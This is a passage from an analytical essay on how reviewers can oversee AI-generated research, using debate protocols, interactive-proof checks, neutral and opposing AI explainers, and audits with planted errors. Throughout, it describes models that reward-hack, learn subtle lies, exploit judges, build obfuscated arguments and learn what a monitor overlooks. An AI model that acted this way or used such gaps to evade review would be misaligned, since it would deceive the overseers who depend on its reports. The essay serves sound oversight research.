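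In practice, trainers penalize only the falsehoods their checks catch. If they catch crude lies and reward subtle ones, the model learns to tell subtle ones. The evidence so far is mixed. Debaters trained on mathematics learned to exploit their judge, but according to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and others provided the first evidence in 2026 that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI system's ratings. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted.

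The developer does have money and a reputation to lose. A contract or a law could hold it responsible for its explainer's false statements, which would restore something like an expert's liability, but somebody would still have to discover the falsehood.

### Choosing the most persuasive explanation

A lawyer might choose an expert witness from ten doctors, but a developer can generate a thousand explanations overnight and send the one that test readers found most convincing. On average, the best of a thousand random draws from a normal distribution lies 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten. A complete log would include the other 999 explanations, but if the developer had already rewarded the model for convincing people during training, the log would not show that earlier selection.

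Selecting for persuasiveness may favour explanations that simply contain more claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change the public's views on British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the questions and had paid time to prepare. The AI systems still moved people's agreement 6.0 points further on a 100-point scale. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, the gap was 4.1 points.

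The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

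These were mostly policy questions, where changing someone's mind doesn't necessarily mean misleading them, and nobody had to examine data or code. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, but that doesn't help a reviewer who signs her decision the same afternoon.

A limit on length, like a court's limit on pages, is sensible but insufficient, because the AI system held to human length still changed opinions by nearly ten points, about as much as the coached debaters did. A better protection against selection is for the reviewer to run the explainer herself, with her own question, and keep the first answer. That answer goes straight to her, so the developer can't discard it the way a litigant can discard a blinded expert's unwelcome opinion.

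### How many checks are enough

In the economic argument for competition, the parties could hide evidence but not forge it. AI research comes closer to this than most testimony, because a reviewer with the code and data can repeat an experiment and compare the results. But she may not be able to afford the largest training runs, and rerunning a flawed benchmark will reproduce the flaw.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out how many checks a person needs. In computer science, an interactive proof lets a weak verifier test a powerful prover's claim by asking about small parts of it. The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover reached the claim. But a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the prover answers.

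Random selection can supply that chance. Suppose an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random, and compares it with the original records. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes such a check when she carries it out correctly, and c the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. Then

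P(a false claim passes one check) ≤ 1 − c(1 − q)

She rejects the claim at the first failed check. She accepts it once it has passed enough checks that the product of these bounds is below her chosen error rate. This limits her risk of accepting a false claim even if the AI system adapts its answers to her earlier questions.

True claims can fail too, because each check gives her another chance to make a mistake. If the AI system always answers adequately, the method guarantees only that she accepts a true claim with probability cⁿ after n checks. For a claim with 100 requirements and a 5% limit on accepting a false one, the numbers are:

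| Requirements that fail if the claim is false | Checks carried out correctly | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 332 | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 99% | 302 | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 32 | 3% |
| 10 | 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 50 | 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 50 | 99% | 5 | 95% |

The first row is an example that Zhang and colleagues discuss, and the others apply their formulas to less fragile claims. The last column gives minimum guarantees, so a reviewer may do better. Even so, random checks are practical when a false claim would show many errors, but not when a single hidden error can invalidate the claim.

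No people took part in the research, so nobody knows what value of c a human reviewer would achieve. Zhang and colleagues simulated a looser version in which one language model questioned another and decided when to accept its answers. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. An AI monitor that works well on familiar problems may therefore be useless on research at the edge of its ability, unless it runs tests.

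### When neither side can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can deliberately build a fragile argument. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people on physics questions. The debater defending the wrong answer could often argue for it in many plausible steps, at least one of them false, without either debater knowing which. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

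Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has publicly found its factors. The honest debater uses a test that proves the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without factoring the number.

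The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might recognize the dishonest argument in the RSA example because it looks so different from the honest one, but they found no such telling difference in the physics debates. Honest arguments could also be long and fragile, and two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half the argument written out.

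The economic models assumed that refuting a claim takes about as much effort as making it. An obfuscated argument violates that assumption even when both sides have the same computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on debate if the argument is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. The claim that a method lowers sycophancy on a given test can meet this standard, since a few reruns would settle it. A 200-step argument that the method will stay safe in much larger models may not meet it, because if one step is false, checking 20 at random has only a 10% chance of finding it.

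*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong, bets on whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly. The prover gains if later estimates, or the person's judgement, move in the direction it bet on, and loses if they move the other way.

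Suppose a prover offers ten steps, one of them false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each step a 90% probability. If the prover bets that a step deserves more, its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting that the step deserves a lower probability also gains nothing on average. The prover can't benefit from hiding an error that it can't locate either, and the estimator can give the whole claim a low probability.

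An honest prover can win only if it can answer every smaller question correctly and its argument is stable. In a stable argument, if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the positive studies, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, because an error in any step invalidates the proof.

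Under this protocol, a dishonest prover has little to gain even when the argument is unstable, but a true claim also loses if the prover has only an unstable argument for it. Losing some true claims is acceptable in training but a serious drawback for research, where some sound results depend on every step of a long derivation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and this kind of debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

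Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee concerns average results over many questions, so a reviewer can't rely on it for any particular claim. The proof shows that a good estimator exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. But it constructs that estimator from the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find one another way. A July 2026 version corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability. The theorem is a good reason to try the protocol with language models, which they leave to future work.

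### Who could appoint a neutral AI explainer

An AI explainer could examine every claim in a batch within hours, far faster and more cheaply than the breast implant panel. American judges mostly avoided appointing experts because they thought few cases needed one, but a reviewer who has no training in the field and faces 1,601 new methods needs an expert for nearly all of them.

Using the same explainer for every claim makes its mistakes more dangerous. If a hundred courts each appoint a different expert and each expert is wrong 10% of the time, about ten decisions will go wrong, mostly for unrelated reasons. A single explainer with the same error rate might be wrong about every claim that contains one particular flaw. Agents trained to win its approval would then produce more claims with that flaw.

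When one developer trains both the AI that does the research and the AI that explains it, letting the developer choose the explainer is like letting a defendant choose the court's expert. A debate doesn't solve this if the developer supplies both debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could favor one side in contests of persuasion by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models.

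Somebody who doesn't answer to the developer, such as an outside auditor or a regulator, therefore has to appoint the explainer. The appointer should choose a model with different training if possible, write its instructions, and make sure it receives the code, data and run logs as well as the mini-paper. The developer must not be able to train its agents on the explainer's verdicts, or the agents will learn what the explainer overlooks.

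A rival company's model would be more independent of the developer, but the rival might benefit from harsh reviews, and the developer would hesitate to send it unpublished research. The appointer could instead run an openly available model on a computer that stays on the developer's premises but can't be altered by the developer. This would keep the research confidential, but the explainer might be less capable.

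A reviewer employed by the developer can't be fully independent, but the developer could still let a separate team choose the explainer, and give that team its own budget and the right to report concerns to someone outside the company.

### Which arrangements carry over

| Court arrangement | Verdict for AI explainers | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeping | Carries over | A screener can rerun code and test a method on every claim without waiting for an objection. An AI system's opinion of the write-up is no substitute. |
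| One side's expert alone | Fails | The developer can select the most persuasive of a thousand explanations, and nobody has a motive to answer it. |
| Opposing hired experts | Carries over with changes | The critic should be a different model, with access to the code and enough computing power to run tests. Both sides need a word limit. Long, fragile arguments remain out of reach. |
| Court-appointed expert | Carries over with changes | Someone independent of the developer must choose and instruct the explainer, and a critic should look for its mistakes. |
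| Single joint expert | Fails | Usually only the developer has a stake in the claim, so there is no opposing party to agree on the choice. |
| Concurrent evidence | Carries over with changes | Two different models can list their disagreements cheaply. The reviewer should also check some of the points on which they agree. |
| Blinded expert | Carries over | The reviewer can remove the developer's name and start a fresh session, and she receives every answer. |
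| Science Court | Carries over with changes | AI systems can act as advocates, but scientists should judge, which limits it to a few important claims. |

Blinding is easier with AI systems than with people, but removing a name may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models acting as judges favoured answers they had written themselves, and in which an answer's length and position affected their judgments. The blinded explainer should therefore be a different model from the one that wrote the paper. If the explainer compares two texts, the reviewer should have it repeat the comparison with the texts in the opposite order.

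A joint statement by two models has a similar weakness, since they may agree because they learned the same mistake. Human experts who concede a point in front of a colleague may instead be protecting their professional reputation. The statement still helps the reviewer find disputes, but the reviewer should give little weight to agreement that no test supports.

The Science Court's main difficulty was separating facts from politics. This should be easier for many claims about AI research, since whether a method lowers a score on a fixed test is a factual question. Whoever is responsible for releasing the model would still have to decide how much sycophancy is acceptable.

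## A worked review of a batch of AI research results

Suppose a developer's agents produce 200 research results a week, and 20 of them are wrong. Four reviewers from outside the field must accept or reject each result. They first screen an AI explainer. Each week they rerun what they can, read a neutral explanation of every remaining result, send a few to a pair of opposing explainers, and record their reasons. An auditor checks their work. The numbers are illustrative unless credited to a source.

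If the reviewers accepted everything, 10% of the accepted results would be wrong. If they are right 78% of the time, on sound and wrong results alike, then on average

wrong results accepted = 20 × 0.22 = 4.4

sound results rejected = 180 × 0.22 = 39.6

They accept 144.8 results, of which about 3% are wrong. But they also reject 39.6 sound results to keep out 15.6 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong result does much more harm than rejecting a sound one.

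The 10% error rate is a guess, and real batches could be far worse. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions nobody has published. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, five systems passed 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of the ten problems. If half of the 200 results were wrong, the same reviewers would accept 100 results, and 22 of those would be wrong.

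### Screening the explainer

The team first gives the explainer results whose status the team already knows. Some should come in pairs that differ only in one flaw. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites a controlled test in which automatic review generators were largely insensitive to faulty reasoning.

The set needs plenty of sound results as well as wrong ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test set of 16 AI-written proofs on which First Proof's referees had agreed, 13 flawed and three correct. If an explainer approved all three correct proofs, the 95% upper confidence limit on how often it rejects correct proofs would still be 63%. If it approved 50 out of 50, the limit would be about 6%.

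An AI judge can have a good overall score and still be poor at screening out flawed proofs. In *SnapJudge* (2026), an AI judge had an 81% chance of scoring a flawed proof as worse than a control proof. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a cut-off that rejects 5% of control proofs would catch only about a third of the flawed ones.

Screening should also show which errors the explainer misses. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a test of 11 AI models on 200 papers with 717 known issues. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found 77.4% of the issues but found every issue in only 46% of the papers. The average model found half of the issues in formal results and 35% of the overclaims in the prose. Saying that a method "removes" sycophancy when it only reduces it is such an overclaim, so the reviewers should compare the wording with the evidence themselves.

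The team must also decide whether the explainer may reject results without a human. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for doing this safely. One AI component searches a solution for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller pieces. Another judges whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. This could help with a problem in the NeurIPS experiment, where the AI reviewer listed damaging flaws alongside trivial complaints. One model's score for ranking bad items above good ones rose from 0.68 to 0.90 (0.5 is guessing) when it judged a specific proposed error instead of a whole solution.

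Nie and colleagues set a ceiling on the share of valid solutions the system may reject, then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. If p is the share of results that are sound, t the share of wrong results the system rejects and f the share of sound ones it rejects, the human workload is

reviews per sound result kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − t) / (p(1 − f))

On research-level problems, the method rejected 60% of invalid solutions with GPT-5-mini, a deliberately weak model, under a 5% ceiling on valid solutions rejected. If only one result in ten is sound, this filter cuts the workload from 10 reviews per sound result to 4.8. In this batch, where nine in ten are sound, it cuts the workload only from 1.11 to 1.05 and discards nine sound results unread.

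The team therefore lets the explainer flag results but not reject them. If it performs as well as that filter, it will flag 21 of the 200 results, including 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

### Rerunning what can be rerun

Before any check, someone copies out each claim in the developer's words, and no one changes it afterwards. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recommends this because an AI system can otherwise replace a claim with a similar one that is easier to confirm. It also recommends translating each check back into a plain sentence and comparing that sentence with the claim. For the sycophancy method, the sentence might be "The code measures how often the model agrees with mistaken users," which is narrower than the developer's claim.

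Their worked example shows how an unintended ambiguity can decide the result. The claim was that the largest value of a certain function is 0.37, but the exact maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788 to five decimal places. Their system therefore tested two readings, that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and that it rounds to 0.37. Two of its three tools disproved the first and proved the second. Someone still has to say which reading the author meant.

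The agent that reruns an experiment should not see the original results. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes giving the agent only the code and a description of the method, so it can't copy the expected numbers.

Suppose the reruns expose five of the 20 wrong results, and a repeat clears any sound result that failed by bad luck. That leaves 180 sound results and 15 wrong ones. Reruns won't reveal a flawed benchmark, and even a result with a formal proof can have other faults. OpenAI had its model use Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, to formalise each argument in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

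### The neutral explanation

Each remaining result takes a reviewer half an hour. She spends ten minutes on the frozen claim and the rerun, writes a provisional decision, and then reads the explanation, which should point out the step with the least support. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), referees repeatedly found that AI systems covered routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones, so a long and careful explanation offers little reassurance.

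The explainer's confidence may not help either. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a mathematics paper published with its own AI review record, notes that all 58 reports in one round stated high confidence. The written reasoning held up fully in 226 cases and only partly in 14.

### How many results can get an opposing pair

The four reviewers have 120 hours a week between them. Their queue holds the 195 remaining results and five test cases from the auditor, and every case gets a neutral explanation. An opposing pair, with its joint statement of disagreement, takes another two hours to read and question. So

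pairs per week = (120 − 200 × 0.5) / 2 = 10

This number is very sensitive to the time spent on ordinary cases. There would be time for 20 pairs if a neutral review took 24 minutes, but none if it took 36.

The 20 hours left are enough for only ten pairs, too few to settle every disagreement between the reviewers and the explainer. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the explainer's flags, the reviewers will accept about nine results that the explainer flagged, two of them wrong, and reject about 42 that it did not flag, nearly 38 of them sound. Pairs for all 51 would take 102 hours.

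The next table compares three ways of using the time. The comparison uses assumed accuracy rates of 78% for reviewers with a neutral explanation and 85% for reviewers with an opposing pair. In the third, the pairs go to the nine flagged results that reviewers wanted to accept and to one high-stakes result, and a different reviewer decides.

| Mix | Reviewer hours | Results decided | Wrong results accepted | Sound results rejected | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
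|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral explanation for all | 100 | 195 | 3.3 | 39.6 | 2.3% |
| Opposing pairs only | 120 | 58.5 | 0.7 | 8.1 | 1.4% |
| Neutral explanation for all, plus ten pairs | 120 | 195 | 1.6 | 40.8 | 1.1% |

Using only opposing pairs leaves more than 130 results undecided every week, so the backlog soon becomes unmanageable. The third mix does better, mostly because of which ten results it reviews a second time. No experiment with human judges has shown that pairs beat a neutral explainer. If reviewers were right only 78% of the time with a pair too, the third mix would still accept just 1.7 wrong results. If the ten were chosen at random from all the results the reviewers had accepted, it would accept 3.1. A result that fooled one reviewer may also fool the next, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

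A developer more worried about losing good research could spend the same 20 hours on ten of the 42 unflagged results that reviewers rejected. That would rescue about 7.6 sound results and let in 0.2 additional wrong ones.

Whichever mix the team uses, reviewers record their reasons and the exact wording of the claim they accepted.

### Auditing with planted errors

The reviewers' real accuracy is unknown, because nobody knows which 20 results are wrong. An auditor can estimate it by planting errors. She takes results that independent teams have reproduced and changes one thing in each, such as removing a control group or changing "reduces" to "removes". She then slips five of these a week into the queue before the explainer sees them.

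After six weeks she has planted 30 errors. If reviewers miss each one with probability m, the chance that they miss none is (1 − m)³⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

So even if all 30 planted errors are caught, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 planted errors without a miss, or 12 weeks, and lowering it to 1% takes 299, or more than a year.

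In this design, the team assumes that reviewers miss 22% of errors, so they should miss six or seven of the 30 planted errors. The chance of missing none is about one in 1,700. If they miss none, either they are much better than the team assumed or the planted errors are too easy to find. If they miss six, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 39%.

This miss rate describes the reviewers and the explainer together. If the explainer flags 24 of the 30 and the reviewers catch the other six unaided, the upper limit on the reviewers' unaided miss rate is still 39%, because it is based on only six cases. The audit would then provide little evidence about whether reviewers catch what the explainer overlooks.

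The auditor must also include results known to be sound, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Five a week would take 2.5 hours, slightly more than one opposing pair takes.

Planted errors differ from natural ones in several ways. The auditor can plant only mistakes that somebody has thought of. All 11 models in the *K2-Horizon* test missed the same 72 of the 717 issues, and a model asked to invent errors for the audit may also fail to think of problems like these. An edited passage may also clash with the rest of the paper, which makes the error easier to spot. Natural errors have already got past an agent's own checks, and the agent may have written its explanation to win approval.

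Specialists should therefore rework a few accepted results chosen at random. If 2.3% of accepted results are wrong, reworking one a week will uncover about one error a year. That is far too few to measure the error rate, but each error may suggest a kind the auditor hadn't thought to plant.

### When a step stops working

| Step | Sign of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The explainer does well on the known cases but misses many planted errors | Replace the known cases, which may have leaked into its training, and screen it again |
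| Reruns | Results pass, but specialists later find the claims wrong | Compare each check with the frozen claim, and order a different test |
| Neutral explanation | Reviewers always agree with the explainer | Give them some explanations known to be wrong, and withhold others |
| Opposing pairs | The two explainers never disagree | Give them a planted error, and replace one with another developer's model |
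| Recorded reasons | Rejections follow the style of the writing | Rewrite some rejected results in a standard format and have someone else review them |
| Audit | Nobody misses a planted error | Plant harder ones, based on errors that specialists have found |

In this design, reviewers disagree with the explainer on about a quarter of the results. If they stopped disagreeing, they would accept six wrong results a week instead of 3.3, but they would reject only nine sound ones instead of 39.6. A manager might reasonably prefer that, but the reviewers would no longer catch any of the explainer's mistakes, and the team would have no protection if the explainer got worse.

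The ten results go to opposing pairs because they are disputed or important, so the explainers should often disagree. If they normally disagree half the time, all ten joint statements would lack a dispute by chance about once in a thousand weeks.

The effect of style is harder to test, because reviewers who are right 78% of the time would often reverse each other even if nothing were rewritten. If their mistakes are independent, a fresh reviewer would accept about 65% of the rejected results unchanged. The team should therefore rewrite only half of the rejected results and see whether fresh reviewers accept more of that half. First Proof did not let its referees rate a comprehensible and correct solution below "minor revisions", however badly written it was, and the same rule would help here.

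### Published procedures from 2026

Eigner and colleagues' procedure is the closest to this design. A person sets the claims at the start, reviews how the AI system interpreted them, decides what to do about each mismatch, and approves the final verdicts. The person looks first at ambiguous claims, disagreements between tools, and inconclusive results. The final report includes how often the person changed the system's course and how often the system changed the person's. These counts would also show whether a reviewer ever overrules the explainer.

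They warn that agreement between AI systems is no evidence that anyone checked the right claim, and this warning applies equally to the opposing pairs here. They have not measured how many errors their procedure catches or how much human time it takes. In their version, one AI model writes both the checks for every tool and the audit, so they suggest having another model or a person repeat a sample of the audits.

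*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes automated checks for everything, human inspection of flagged items and a random sample, and full review only for high-stakes claims. This saves a lot of time, but if reviewers read a random fifth of the 195 results, about 12 of the other 156 (7.7%) would be wrong before anyone looked at the flagged items. That error rate may be acceptable for minor results that nobody will build on.

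Other procedures give each result more human time than this team has. *The Last Human-Written Paper* allows days to weeks for human review after the automated stages. Even one eight-hour day per result would limit the team to 15 results a week. In First Proof's second round, about 30 specialists judged 39 anonymised solutions, with at least two reports on each, mostly during a two-day meeting. At that pace, two reports on each of 200 results would take about 60 specialists a full working week.

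Google's Paper Assistant Tool checks work at an earlier stage. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which authors used it before submitting papers to two computer science conferences. A developer's agents could do the same, as long as the review team used a different explainer.

In September 2026 an advisory group of mathematicians published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*. For results that nobody yet understands, it recommends that developers formalise proofs as far as possible, state clearly what they have not formalised, and publish the prompts and the cost. They should also report how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve, so that a sceptical reader can allow for selection.

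A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the release included data on how many problems OpenAI had attempted, but a company representative said about half of the results had not been fully verified. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, of which only one had a formally verified proof.

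OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. The calculations for the batch of 200 treat each result as separate, but agents often build on their own earlier work. The team should therefore record which results depend on which and, whenever it finds an error, recheck the results that depend on the faulty one.
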